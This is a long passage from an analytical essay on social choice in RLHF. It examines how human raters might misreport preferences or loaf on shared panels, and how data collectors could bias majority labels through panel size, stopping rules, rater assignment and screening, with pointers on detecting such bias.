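Even the first lie may benefit a rater, because strong optimisation magnifies small score gaps, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). If training multiplies score gaps by five and the model starts with no preference between A and B, B's lead of 0.31 makes the model choose B over A about 82% of the time, and one lie reduces that to 50%.

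Longer rankings give a dishonest rater more influence. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank up to nine responses at a time. In a ranking of nine, an honest rater who puts A first and B second gives A one more pairwise win than B. A rater who dishonestly moves B to the bottom gives A eight more wins than B, which widens A's lead over B as much as eight of those honest rankings would.

*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) compares voting rules by how many extra honest copies of a ballot would be worth as much as a lie. For the Borda count, that number has a limit that doesn't depend on how many voters there are, but for most of the other rules in the study it can grow in proportion to the electorate. So although the Borda count is easy to manipulate, a single liar's influence remains small in a large pool.

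Storing only majority labels would defeat the two A supporters' plan, since B still beats C by three votes to two and A already wins on majority labels. But majority labels let raters gain by misreporting in other cases. Suppose three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B. If they vote honestly, A beats both B and C. If the second rater falsely votes for C over A, the labels become A over B, B over C and C over A, and the reward model gives all three responses the same score. The second rater would prefer this tie to a clear win for A if they think B is excellent and the other two are about equally poor.

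A similar problem arises when one decision depends on several votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* describes a panel that wants to release an output only if it is both safe and helpful. One rater thinks it is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both safe and helpful. If the collector follows the majority on each question, the output is released, although two of the three raters would withhold it. The first rater can prevent this by falsely calling the output unsafe.

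Taking medians doesn't solve this problem in general. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that raters can't manipulate the median on a single question, but that the medians on linked questions can contradict one another. For a broad class of linked questions, it proves that no rule can prevent manipulation while always giving consistent answers, treating all raters equally and meeting a further neutrality condition.

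### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and RLHF

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the central result on strategic voting in the 1970s. It covers any rule that takes a ranking from each voter and picks one winner, provided at least three alternatives can win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks one particular voter's favourite. The Borda count and the Copeland rule aren't dictatorships, so a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting under either one. The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote on one comparison, because there are only two alternatives.

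*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the theorem to methods that train a model on labels from k raters, where k corresponds to pool size rather than panel size. Each rater values a response by a weighted sum of its features. The methods estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, and the goal is a model whose responses have the highest average value across raters.

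The paper uses a small example to show that raters can manipulate existing methods. The example has two features, which we can call thoroughness and warmth. The first rater cares only about thoroughness and the second only about warmth.

| | Thoroughness | Warmth | Total value, honest reports | Total value after the first rater's lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
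| Response b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When raters report honestly, the method picks response a, which is worth 0.5 to each rater. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like thoroughness, the method picks response b, which is worth 0.75 to the first rater and zero to the second. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect the worst-off rater.

In a second example, one liar can do far more damage. The responses have a feature that no rater cares about, such as the number of bullet points. All the raters but one want thoroughness, and response a has plenty of it. Response b has no thoroughness, a trace of warmth and a great many bullet points. The remaining rater cares only about warmth but pretends to care intensely about bullet points, so the method picks response b. That rater gains the trace of warmth, and the others gain nothing. Because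 the trace can be arbitrarily small, the total value can fall almost to zero.

Making the method strategyproof can also make its results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible total for some preferences. With 40 raters, that is 2.5%.

The proof turns an election into a training problem by treating each alternative as a response and each voter as a rater who values their first choice at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1 and everything else at close to 0. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, which by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem must either let one voter dictate the outcome or choose only between two fixed responses.

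Suppose the method follows the first rater, who ranks response a first and response b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The method picks a, which has a total value of about 1, although b has a total value of almost k. A method that chooses between two fixed responses fails when everyone finds both nearly worthless.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the bound. By a later theorem of Gibbard's, a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over rules that let one rater decide and rules that choose between two fixed responses. If k raters each have a different favourite but all share the same second choice, a rater drawn at random to decide picks a response worth about 1 in total across raters, while the shared second choice is worth almost k.

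### How far the worst cases carry

The example in which one liar ruins the result depends on honest raters having weak preferences. The model limits how strong any one rater's preferences can be. The liar reports a preference at that limit, while the honest raters' preferences reach it only when added together. With 40 raters, each honest rater's preference is 1/39 as strong as the one the liar reports. If the honest raters all had preferences at the limit, the same lie would fail.

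The imbalance is still possible in practice, because these methods estimate how strong a preference is from how consistently a rater chooses. A rater with a mild preference for thoroughness will sometimes choose the less thorough response, while a rater who lies can pick the response with more bullet points every time. A method that gives each rater one equal vote per comparison would be less exposed to this.

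The 1/k bound relies on a different pattern, in which raters share a second choice that they find almost perfect and consider most other responses worthless. It also requires honesty to be every rater's best strategy, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues get much better results with a median-based method by restricting the problem and allowing a small incentive to lie.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find conditions under which raters do best by voting honestly in ordinary pooled training. If the finished model faces the same mix of comparisons as the raters did, pooled training has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each comparison and following that person's choice, so a false vote would only make the model more likely to choose the response the rater likes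 less. The result also assumes that a weighted sum of features captures each rater's preferences, and that a rater always votes for the same response in a given pair, so a liar can reverse a vote but not exaggerate its strength.

The apparent contradiction with the A, B, C example comes from a difference in how people use the model. If it must later choose between B and C as often as between the other pairs, the lie hurts A's supporters, because the model now picks C over B more often. If the model only produces its top-scoring response, it never chooses between B and C, and the lie does them no harm. A chat model is closer to the second case, because it writes its own responses after training towards high scores.

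Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured how much is lost by using a strategyproof rule, which follows the preferences of a randomly chosen participant. They used four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and language model responses, the last with 2,387 raters. In theory the rule's losses have no limit, and they are worst when a few people care intensely about something that a large majority weakly opposes. This pattern did not occur in the data, and the rule lost only a limited part of the best possible total. The study estimated preferences from people's recorded choices and treated those choices as honest, so it did not measure how much lying the rule would prevent.

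### When careful rating stops being worth the effort

A rater who doesn't want to steer the model may still put in less effort when others judge the same comparison. Suppose one response is correct, and a careful rater picks it 80% of the time, while a rater who guesses picks it 50% of the time. Suppose also that the rater values the effort saved by guessing at 5% of what a correct label is worth to them.

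A rater's care affects the label only when the other raters split evenly. It then raises the chance of a correct label by 30 percentage points, so it is worth the effort only if the chance of an even split is above 5/30, or one in six. If the others are careful, the two other members of a panel of three split with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and care gains 9.6% of the label's value. On a panel of five, the other four split evenly with probability 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 15.4%, and the gain is 4.6%.

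Five raters therefore can't all be relied on to be careful. In one stable outcome, four are careful and one guesses. None of the four would switch to guessing, because each would lose 7.2% to save effort worth 5%. The label is correct 89.6% of the time, the same as with three careful raters, so the two extra judgments don't make it more accurate.

Alternatively, all raters may behave alike, each taking care only some of the time. They guess just often enough to make care worth the effort.

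| Panel size | Gain from care if the others are careful | Share of ratings made with care | Label correct if all are careful | Label correct in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| 9 | 1.4% | 57% | 98% | 86% |
| 25 | 0.02% | 0% | 99.96% | 50% |

The final column shows the result when everyone uses this mixed strategy. A panel of nine is less accurate than a panel of three. On a panel of 25, one person's care adds only 4.8% even if everyone else guesses, so nobody is careful and the label is random. The Condorcet jury theorem predicts better decisions from larger panels because it assumes that each rater's accuracy stays fixed as the panel grows.

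The largest panel that can remain fully careful depends heavily on how much effort care takes. If that effort is equivalent to 1% of the label's value, panels of up to nine can remain fully careful, but a panel of eleven can't.

Economists have studied the same problem in juries and committees. Mukhopadhaya (2003) showed that larger juries can make worse decisions when following the trial takes effort, and Persico (2004) studied how to choose a committee's size and voting rule when members must decide whether to gather information. A majority vote on one comparison has the same structure, though neither paper is about preference labels.

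### When raters don't know the panel size

Hiding the panel size from raters weakens their incentive to exaggerate to shift the average, but doesn't remove it. For a rater who wants an average of 5 and expects the others to average 6, the best report is 4 on a panel of two and 0 on a panel of six. If the size is hidden and the rater thinks both sizes are equally likely, the report that minimises the expected squared distance from 5 is 3.6, which gives an average of 4.8 on the small panel and 5.6 on the large one.

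A report of 3.6 is less extreme than the report of 2 that would be best on a panel known to have four members, the average of the two possible sizes. The rater exaggerates less because overshooting does more harm on a small panel. But 3.6 is still lower than the honest report of 5. Under this measure of distance, honesty is best only if the rater is certain of being the only rater.

For effort, hiding the size can help or hurt. Suppose the collector sends half of all comparisons to panels of three and half to panels of five, without telling raters which is which. For every eight judgments, three are on a panel of three and five are on a panel of five, so a rater should expect to be on the larger panel more often than not. If the others are careful, the average gain from care is

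(3/8) × 9.6% + (5/8) × 4.6% = 6.5%

This exceeds the 5% cost, so being careful is now worthwhile for raters even on panels of five. If the panels instead have three and nine members, three-quarters of judgments are on the larger panels and the average gain falls to 3.4%. Raters have less reason to be careful even on panels of three, where they would have been careful if they had known the panel's size.

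Myerson (1998) studies the same kind of inference in games with an uncertain number of players. A person asked to vote should take that as a sign that the electorate may be large. In his main model, where the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, this upward adjustment exactly offsets leaving the voter out of the count, so the voter's estimate of how many other people are voting equals an outsider's estimate of the total.

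The collector could also let each rater believe that they are the only one judging. As long as raters believe this, they behave best in both calculations, because a rater who expects to be alone reports the honest 5 and gains 30% from being careful.

Hiding the panel size does little to prevent the lie in the A, B, C example. A's supporters help A by voting for C over B however many others are voting, and they need to know only that B is the main rival. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* notes that people have less incentive to manipulate when they don't know others' preferences or the voting rule. It also warns that a collector often can't guarantee this ignorance, and compares relying on it to relying on obscurity for computer security.

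### Whether these motives apply to paid raters

A paid rater can benefit from a strategic lie only if they care how the finished model behaves and have some idea of how others will vote and how the collector will combine the votes. Contractors who judge thousands of unrelated comparisons rarely see how their votes affected the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, but this does not show how common each is. The strategic motive is more plausible for volunteers, activists or stakeholder groups who join to influence the model.

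Some raters may have no settled preference to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from details of how the question is asked. In their analysis of RLHF data, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors of this size can occur even when no rater is trying to influence the outcome.

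Panel size may not change how much influence a rater who does care about the finished model has over it. In the earlier budget of 1,000 judgments shared among 50 people, each rater supplies 2% of the votes whether panels have one member or five. If the collector keeps every vote and weights them equally, each rater's share of the training data is also 2% in both cases. A rater who judges an item alone therefore decides its label but still has little influence on the model.

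Changes in how developers collect labels could make strategic voting easier. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) suggests alternating between collecting labels and training, and showing raters how the current model behaves before they judge more examples, so that they have accurate beliefs about what it can do. The paper adds that this may also show raters how their preferences influence training, which a strategic rater could use.

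Saving effort requires much less knowledge than misreporting, so it seems the more likely motive in paid work. But the calculation above assumes that raters value a correct label for its own sake. Someone who earns a flat fee and doesn't care about the label gains nothing from being careful on a panel of any size, and hiding the panel size wouldn't change that. Such a rater's effort depends on professional pride, habit and the risk that the collector will check the work.

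Some raters may instead try to match the majority. *The Ordinal Annotation Game* (Pinitas, 2026) describes raters who weigh the effort of changing an answer against a wish to agree with a majority they never see. Effort here means how often a person changed the recorded answer, not how closely they paid attention. In one experiment, 20 people tracked changes in colour or pitch, and those who changed their answers more often also agreed with the majority more. In another, five researchers tracked how engaging video game clips were, and the relationship was reversed. These five had also taken part in the first experiment, but the other 15 participants in it were student volunteers, and the two experiments used different material. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that raters make this trade-off.

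A collector that rewards agreement would give raters a direct motive to misreport. Suppose raters earn a bonus for matching the majority of the other raters, and one rater prefers the short necklace answer but believes that 60% of people prefer the long one. The rater would expect a false vote for the long answer to earn the bonus 60% of the time with one other rater, 68% with five others and 85% with 25, so the expected bonus lost by voting honestly grows with the size of the panel.

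## How the collector could steer the labels

A rater can influence a label only by voting, while the collector decides how many people vote, who they are, what they compare and when the voting ends. Each of these choices can change the label even if every rater answers honestly and the collector never alters a vote.

Political scientists and computer scientists call this kind of influence "control". In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) imagine a chairman who wants a particular candidate to win and can add, delete or divide up voters or candidates. The chairman knows every voter's preferences, and everyone votes sincerely. They chose these assumptions to favour the chairman, so that any remaining obstacle would be a real one. They compare two voting rules, both of which become a simple majority vote when there are only two candidates. Controlling a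 comparison between two responses therefore mostly requires counting votes.

In the calculations below, the collector favours the short necklace answer, which 40% of people prefer.

### Choosing the panel size

In the earlier calculation for random panels, the short answer wins 40% of labels from single raters, 32% from panels of five and 15% from panels of 25. A collector could therefore raise the short answer's share of labels by using smaller panels, or the long answer's share by using larger ones.

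Using one panel size for the whole dataset limits this power, because the collector's favourite is usually popular on some comparisons and unpopular on others. Suppose it has 40% support on half of the comparisons and 60% on the rest. If every panel has the same odd number of raters, the favourite wins half the labels. But if the collector uses single raters where the favourite is unpopular and panels of 25 where it is popular, it wins 40% of the labels in the first half and 85% in the second, or 62% overall. This takes the same number of ratings as giving every comparison a panel of 13.

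The collector must know roughly how raters will split on each comparison before choosing the panel size for it, perhaps from a pilot or from similar comparisons. The method also works only with majority labels. If the developer instead stores the share of votes for each comparison, the expected average remains 50% whatever the panel sizes.

### Stopping when the favoured response leads

A collector that sees votes as they arrive can steer the label toward the short answer without knowing the split in advance. It can ask raters one at a time and stop as soon as the short answer leads by one vote. If it reaches a limit first, it records a win for the long answer.

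The short answer's lead follows a random walk. It rises by one with probability p, the short answer's support, and falls by one with probability 1 − p. Let h be the chance that the lead ever reaches +1. Either the first vote takes it there, or the lead drops to −1 and must then climb one step twice, with chance h each time:

h = p + (1 − p)h²

The solutions are h = 1 and h = p/(1 − p), and the smaller one is the correct probability. With 40% support, the short answer has a two-thirds chance of leading at some point. With 50% support or more, it is certain to lead eventually, although at exactly 50% the expected number of raters needed is infinite.

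With a limit of nine raters, the short answer can take its first lead after one, three, five, seven or nine votes. The number of vote sequences that produce a first lead at each of these points is 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. A sequence of 2k + 1 votes contains k + 1 votes for the short answer, so its probability is p^(k + 1) × (1 − p)^k. For an evenly split population, the total is

1/2 + 1/8 + 2/32 + 5/128 + 14/512 = 0.754

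The table gives the favoured response's chance of winning under a fixed panel of nine and under this stopping rule with different limits.

| Support | Fixed panel of nine | Stop early, up to 3 raters | Up to 5 | Up to 9 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 23% | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 27% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 69% | 75% | 100% |
| 60% | 73% | 74% | 81% | 88% | 100% |

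Stopping early also saves money. With 40% support and a limit of nine, the collector uses about five raters per comparison on average.

A collector could follow such a rule without meaning to. Suppose a reviewer checks only the labels that look wrong and asks two more people about each, which is the three-rater rule in the table. If the reviewer thinks short answers are better, the short answer wins 50% of the time, compared with 35% if three people judged every comparison.

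Soft labels don't remove this bias. When the population is evenly split and the limit is nine votes, the average recorded share for the favoured response is 74%, because many panels stop at 1–0. Pooling every vote from many such comparisons recovers the true 50%, because each vote is still a random draw from the population and the stopping rule affects only the number of draws.

Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, study the same power when one person controls the flow of evidence and another decides. One of their examples is a committee chair who chooses when to end a discussion and call a vote. The chair has no secret information, and everyone sees each piece of evidence as it arrives. The committee's belief depends on how many more signals point one way than the other, so it too follows a random walk.

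Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be good or bad, and the committee will hire once it is two-thirds sure that the candidate is good. The chair wants to hire the candidate either way. If the chair cares much more about getting the hire than about avoiding outright rejection, the chair's best strategy is to stop the discussion when the committee's belief reaches two-thirds, and otherwise to continue until the committee is almost certain that the candidate is bad. If the candidate is bad, the committee still hires them half the time.

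The committee understands what the chair is doing and correctly believes that two-thirds of the candidates it hires are good. A reward model trained on majority labels lacks this protection because its training data don't include the stopping rule. If a response wins 75% of the labels, the model learns that 75% of people prefer it.

Brocas and Carrillo point out that the chair gains nothing if the chance of hiring rises linearly with the committee's belief. The chair's power comes from a threshold or some other non-linearity. Because majority labels have a threshold at half the votes and pooled votes have none, the stopping rule biases only the majority labels.

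The chair also has less power if the committee can investigate for itself. Suppose learning the truth costs the committee 30% of the value of its safe option, which is to neither hire nor reject. Under the model's formula, the chair must continue until the committee is 80% sure, and the committee hires a bad candidate only a quarter of the time. A developer that can pay for fresh labels on a sample of comparisons has a similar check on a contractor. According to a University of Southern California news release about the published version of the paper, competition between information sources weakens the effect and can remove it.

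### Assigning raters to panels

The collector can also change the result by assigning the same raters to different panels. Suppose nine raters judge three similar comparisons in panels of three, and four of them prefer short answers. If the collector puts two of these four on one panel and the other two on another, short answers win two of the three labels, although only 44% of the raters prefer them.

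There are 126 ways to place the four among the nine seats, and 27 of them give this split, so it happens by chance 21% of the time. In all the other placements, short answers win one label.

The collector can assign raters to panels the way a gerrymanderer assigns voters to districts. An answer needs (n + 1)/2 supporters to win on a panel of n, and extra supporters don't change the result. If 40% of a large pool prefer short answers and everyone judges the same number of comparisons, the collector can make short answers win in at most 0.8 × n/(n + 1) of the panels.

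| Panel size | Short answers win, random assignment | Short answers win, most favourable assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 67% |
| 9 | 27% | 72% |
| 25 | 15% | 77% |

Larger panels protect the majority view if assignment is random, but give more power to a collector that chooses who sits where.

Bartholdi and colleagues also study dividing voters into groups, but in their version two committees each nominate a candidate and the whole electorate then votes between the nominees. With two candidates, this final vote stops a candidate preferred by only a minority from winning, because that candidate would need a majority in both committees. Preference labelling has no final vote by the whole pool of raters, so each panel's decision stands.

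Assignment gives the collector more influence when only some comparisons concern the question they care about. Under the earlier budget of 1,000 judgments, 50 raters make 20 each, and panels of five cover 200 comparisons. If 40 of these are about length, the collector needs three supporters of short answers on each for a majority, or 120 places in total. Six raters, 12% of the pool, can fill those places with their allotted 20 judgments each and decide all 40 labels. If the developer keeps every vote instead of the majority label, 60% of the votes on length still favour short answers even when the other two panel members always disagree.

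### Recruiting and removing raters

The necklace panel voted 3–2 for the long answer. A collector that wants the short answer to win can add two people who prefer it, making the vote 4–3, or remove two people who prefer the long answer, making it 2–1. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that changing the winner by adding or deleting voters is computationally easy under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, because whoever runs the election only has to count which voters help or hurt the candidate they favor.

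Selection of the whole pool is harder to notice and affects every later label, and a large pool doesn't correct it. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) cites a study by Allcott of 111 energy-saving trials that covered more than 8 million Americans. The company that ran the programmes started at sites where they worked well, so even a sample this large gave a poor estimate of the average national effect.

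A collector can also shape the pool of raters with a test. Suppose it gives every rater ten comparisons and removes anyone who matches fewer than eight of its reference answers. Eight of the comparisons have a clear answer, and every rater has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The other two concern length, and the reference answer to both is the shorter response.

Raters who prefer short answers can make two mistakes on the clear questions and still pass, so 99% of them pass. Raters who prefer long answers lose two marks for that preference, so they must get all eight clear questions right, and only 66% pass. The share of raters who prefer short answers therefore rises from 40% to 50%, and a random panel of 25 chooses the short answer half the time instead of 15% of the time. Raising the pass mark to nine would exclude everyone who consistently prefers long answers.

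The collector can steer the labels this way without knowing anything about individual raters. It only has to include its own preference among the reference answers, and it might do so without realising that the question is contested.

The collector can also combine these actions for a larger effect. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) studies election control that combines several of them. With 40% support, the short answer wins 27% of labels from fixed random panels of nine. If the collector first uses the test to raise support to 50%, then stops voting whenever the short answer leads, the short answer wins 75% of labels with the same maximum panel size.

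The choice of raters matters more when raters have more freedom. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges. Raters should have little to decide when the written principles all favour the same response. They have more freedom when the principles conflict and they must choose which one takes priority, or when the principles give no guidance.

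Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge every pair of responses in two public safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, against 21 principles. The principles conflicted on about 15–20% of pairs. When the principles agreed on which response was better, the human raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. These percentages aren't rates of rater error, because the principles came from a separate project and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. But they suggest that raters used a good deal of judgment, which the collector influences by choosing the raters.

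The paper also measures how often raters side with one principle when it conflicts with another. A collector that keeps rater identities could calculate this for each person, then send comparisons where safety and helpfulness conflict to people who put helpfulness first. An auditor with the same records could use the measure to check whether the collector had done this.

### Choosing the comparisons and discarding labels

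The collector's choice of which responses to compare, and in what order, can matter as much as who judges them. Suppose three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the collector compares two responses and then compares the winner with the third, the response that enters last always wins. A Condorcet winner, which beats every other response head to head, would win in any order. Bartholdi and colleagues show that the chairman of an election can quickly find an order that makes a given candidate win, or establish that no such order exists.

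The collector can also leave out an inconvenient comparison. In the earlier five-rater example, A beats B by 3–2, A beats C by 3–2 and B beats C by 5–0. If the collector leaves out the comparison between A and B, training on every vote still ranks B above A, because B did better against C. Training on majority labels leaves A and B tied, since each has one win over C.

Discarding votes gives the collector more power than stopping early. If each rater has a 40% chance of choosing the short answer, and the collector asks three raters separately and keeps a single vote, choosing one for the short answer whenever there is one, the short answer wins with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. With five raters, the probability is 92%. The finished dataset shows one rater per comparison, as many ordinary datasets do, so the rater count doesn't reveal the discarded votes.

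*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) analyses this kind of selection, in which someone observes k results and shows an evaluator the n most favourable, much as an exam candidate might choose which questions to answer. The evaluator can learn more from selected results than from the same number of random ones. When errors follow a normal distribution, the highest results are closer together than random ones, so an evaluator who allows for the selection gets a more precise measurement. Selection makes the evaluator worse off if the errors follow an exponential distribution instead.

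The evaluator must know about the selection to benefit from it. A developer that knew each label was the best of three could infer 40% support from a 78% win rate, while one that took the labels at face value would train its model on the 78%.

If the sender can show as many results as it likes, a suspicious evaluator assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the sender ends up revealing everything. A developer could likewise refuse to trust a contractor's labels unless they arrive with the full votes. The standard training loss does not adjust for withheld votes.

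The 2021 paper also applies its results to jury selection, where lawyers on both sides can strike jurors. Di Tillio and colleagues relate this to an evaluator who sees the median of a larger group, because the two sides remove people from opposite ends. When a collector removes raters, there is no opposing party to remove raters from the other end.

### What the collector tells raters

Instructions can lead raters to apply a standard other than their own, as in the hate speech experiment. If the collector asks which response best fits company policy (one of Coyne's examples), a rater who prefers long answers could honestly choose the short one.

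The collector can also influence the labels by misleading raters about the panel's size. In the earlier example of numerical scores, a rater who wants an average of 5 and expects the others to average 6 reports 0 on a panel of six. If the collector wants a high score, it can falsely tell the rater that the panel has two members. The rater then reports 4, and the average of all six scores is 5.67 instead of 5.

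With votes, the collector could try to discourage its opponents from making an effort. Suppose 60% of raters favor long answers and 40% favor short ones. The collector tells only the supporters of long answers that many other people are judging the same comparison, and a third of those supporters start answering at random. Short answers then get the original 40% of votes plus, on average, half of the 20% cast at random, for an expected share of 50%. This works only if the collector knows who holds which view and the raters react as it hopes.

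### Legitimate reasons for the same choices

Most of these choices also have ordinary uses. If raters stand in for the designers, the length test above is a legitimate way to enforce a house style. Screening becomes a problem when the collector presents the remaining raters' votes as public opinion, or when a test meant to detect carelessness also removes people for their views. Coyne recommends separating the questions and using a different procedure for each. A collector could then screen raters strictly on style without using the same test to decide who judges political questions.

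*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* takes a less permissive view of the designers' role, arguing that people affected by a model have a legitimate interest in which labels developers use and where they collect them, even if those people never rate anything. This argument is more persuasive for questions that divide the public than for matters of style.

Adaptive panels can save money without favouring either response. A collector can stop a panel of five as soon as one response has three votes, because the remaining votes can't change the majority. With a 60/40 split, this takes an average of 4.1 raters and gives the same labels as asking all five. The collector can instead keep adding raters until either response leads by three votes. At the same split, the majority view then wins 77% of the time with an average of 8.1 raters, while a fixed panel would need 13 to do as well.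 By contrast, a collector using the stopping rule that favours short answers accepts a one-vote lead for the shorter response but asks more raters when the longer one leads by one vote.

A further objection is that collectors don't know enough to steer thousands of labels. This is a good reason to doubt that they could do so through elaborate assignment of raters or by choosing a different panel size for each comparison. It is less convincing for stopping rules, since the collector only has to see the votes, or for reference answers, since it only has to know what it wants.

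Collectors can also learn about raters from their past work. Suppose half the raters choose short answers 60% of the time and the other half choose them 40% of the time. A collector that classifies each person by their majority choice over 20 comparisons, and flips a coin for ties, will misclassify about 19% of raters. People who have made thousands of judgments, or who have stronger preferences, are much easier to classify.

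A lack of computing power is unlikely to stop a collector from steering the labels. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that choosing which voters to add, delete or divide can be very hard computationally when the goal is to make one of many candidates a Condorcet winner, since each voter affects several contests at once. They caution that their proof covers the worst cases in large elections and doesn't show that a typical election is hard to control. A collector choosing five raters from a pool of 50 has about 2.1 million possible panels, which a computer can check one by one.

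A stronger objection is that a developer rarely needs to steer raters, because it can write stricter guidelines, overrule labels it dislikes or write its own. Manipulating the panel makes more sense for a developer that wants its labels to look independent, or for a contractor whose interests differ from the developer's. For example, a contractor paid for high agreement has a reason to remove dissenters, whichever response they prefer.

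### Whether collectors have done this

The calculations show what a collector could do, but none of the studies of control or persuasion documents anyone using these methods on preference labels. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI chose labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers, while Anthropic largely let crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions, and both companies described these choices openly. OpenAI's criterion would have affected which views its pool of labellers contained, but it doesn't show that the company was trying to change the result of particular comparisons.

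Medicine offers evidence that people with a stake in the result sometimes interfere with assignment. Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) describe Schulz's account of clinical investigators who held sealed envelopes up to the light to learn which treatment the next patient would receive, so that they could influence it. Schulz and colleagues found that reported treatment effects were about 40% larger in trials that hid the assignment poorly. Those trials may have had other weaknesses, so interference may not explain the whole difference.

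Laboratory experiments also suggest that people recognise these opportunities. In *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection*, participants playing a researcher manipulated the sample largely as theory predicts, and they always benefited from being able to do so. Participants playing the evaluator departed significantly from the predictions. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey tested a game in *Information Gatekeepers* in which two opponents pay to collect public evidence to influence a decision. Their participants also behaved much as predicted, with mistakes in about 15% of cases. Both experiments gave people a clear incentive and a simple task, whereas someone managing a labelling project may have neither.

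One-sided stopping can be detected only if a dataset records how many votes each response received in every comparison, not just which response won. Under the rule described above, the favoured response would always win by exactly one vote and would lose only in panels of the maximum size. A collector that stopped early only to save money would not produce this pattern, because it would stop just as early when the other response was ahead.

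## Experiments on raters who know they share the task

The effort calculation above assumed that raters estimate how likely their vote is to matter and then decide whether to be careful. Psychologists have tested the effect of sharing a task more directly, by changing what people believe about how many others are doing the same work. They usually find that people put in less effort when their work is pooled with others' than when it is kept separate, an effect called social loafing.

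Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) coined the term "social loafing" in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, which reports two experiments on clapping and shouting. Groups can lose output because people try less or because they coordinate badly, as when sound waves cancel each other out. To separate the two causes, the researchers gave participants headphones that played a constant recording of shouting. Participants couldn't hear whether others were joining in, so they could believe they were shouting in a group when they were shouting alone.

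According to the summary in *Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure* (Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues, 1985), people who believed that one other person was shouting with them produced 82% as much sound as when they thought they were alone. With five imagined companions, they produced 74%. The first companion therefore accounts for 18 percentage points of the loss and the next four for only 8. *The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) found a similar pattern in rope pulling. Performance fell as group size rose from one person to two or three, with no significant further drop up to six.

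The effort calculation predicts a different pattern, in which raters stay careful up to a certain panel size and then become less careful as the panel grows. Shouting and pulling a rope involve no judgment, but if judging resembles shouting, most of the loss in effort comes from telling raters that they have any company, and going from three raters to five
 loses little more.

### Judging alone or as one of several

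In 1977, Petty, Harkins, Williams and Latané extended the question from physical work to evaluation by comparing people who believed they were the only evaluator with people who believed they were one of several. Shepperd and Taylor (1999), in *Social Loafing and Expectancy-Value Theory*, list the experiment among several that varied group size. They report that people in this research typically work harder when they think their contribution is indispensable.

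In *Cognitive Effort in Additive Task Groups*, Weldon and Gargano (1985) told 23 men that they were taking part in a study of students' work preferences and asked them to evaluate a series of job descriptions. Men who believed they shared responsibility for the evaluations completed fewer of them and used simpler strategies than men who believed they were solely responsible. In a second experiment, 41 men and women did the same task. Sole judges used more of the available information than those who shared the task, and a linear model predicted their ratings better.

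A linear model of this kind predicts a judge's ratings from a weighted sum of the facts in each description. If the descriptions give the pay, the hours and the length of the commute, a judge who ignores the commute gets a weight near zero for it. The predictions are accurate when a judge weighs the facts the same way every time, and less accurate when the judge's attention wanders and similar jobs get different scores. Poor predictions could also mean that a judge followed a rule the model can't express, such as rejecting every job below a certain salary. But the judges who shared the task also used less information, so reduced effort seems the more likely explanation.

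These measures describe how the judges worked, and judges can work less carefully without giving higher or lower ratings on average. A judge who ignores the commute rates distant jobs too high and nearby jobs too low, and these errors may cancel across the whole series. They don't cancel when two jobs differ only in the commute, because the judge has no basis for choosing between them.

### Scoring ideas at a computer terminal

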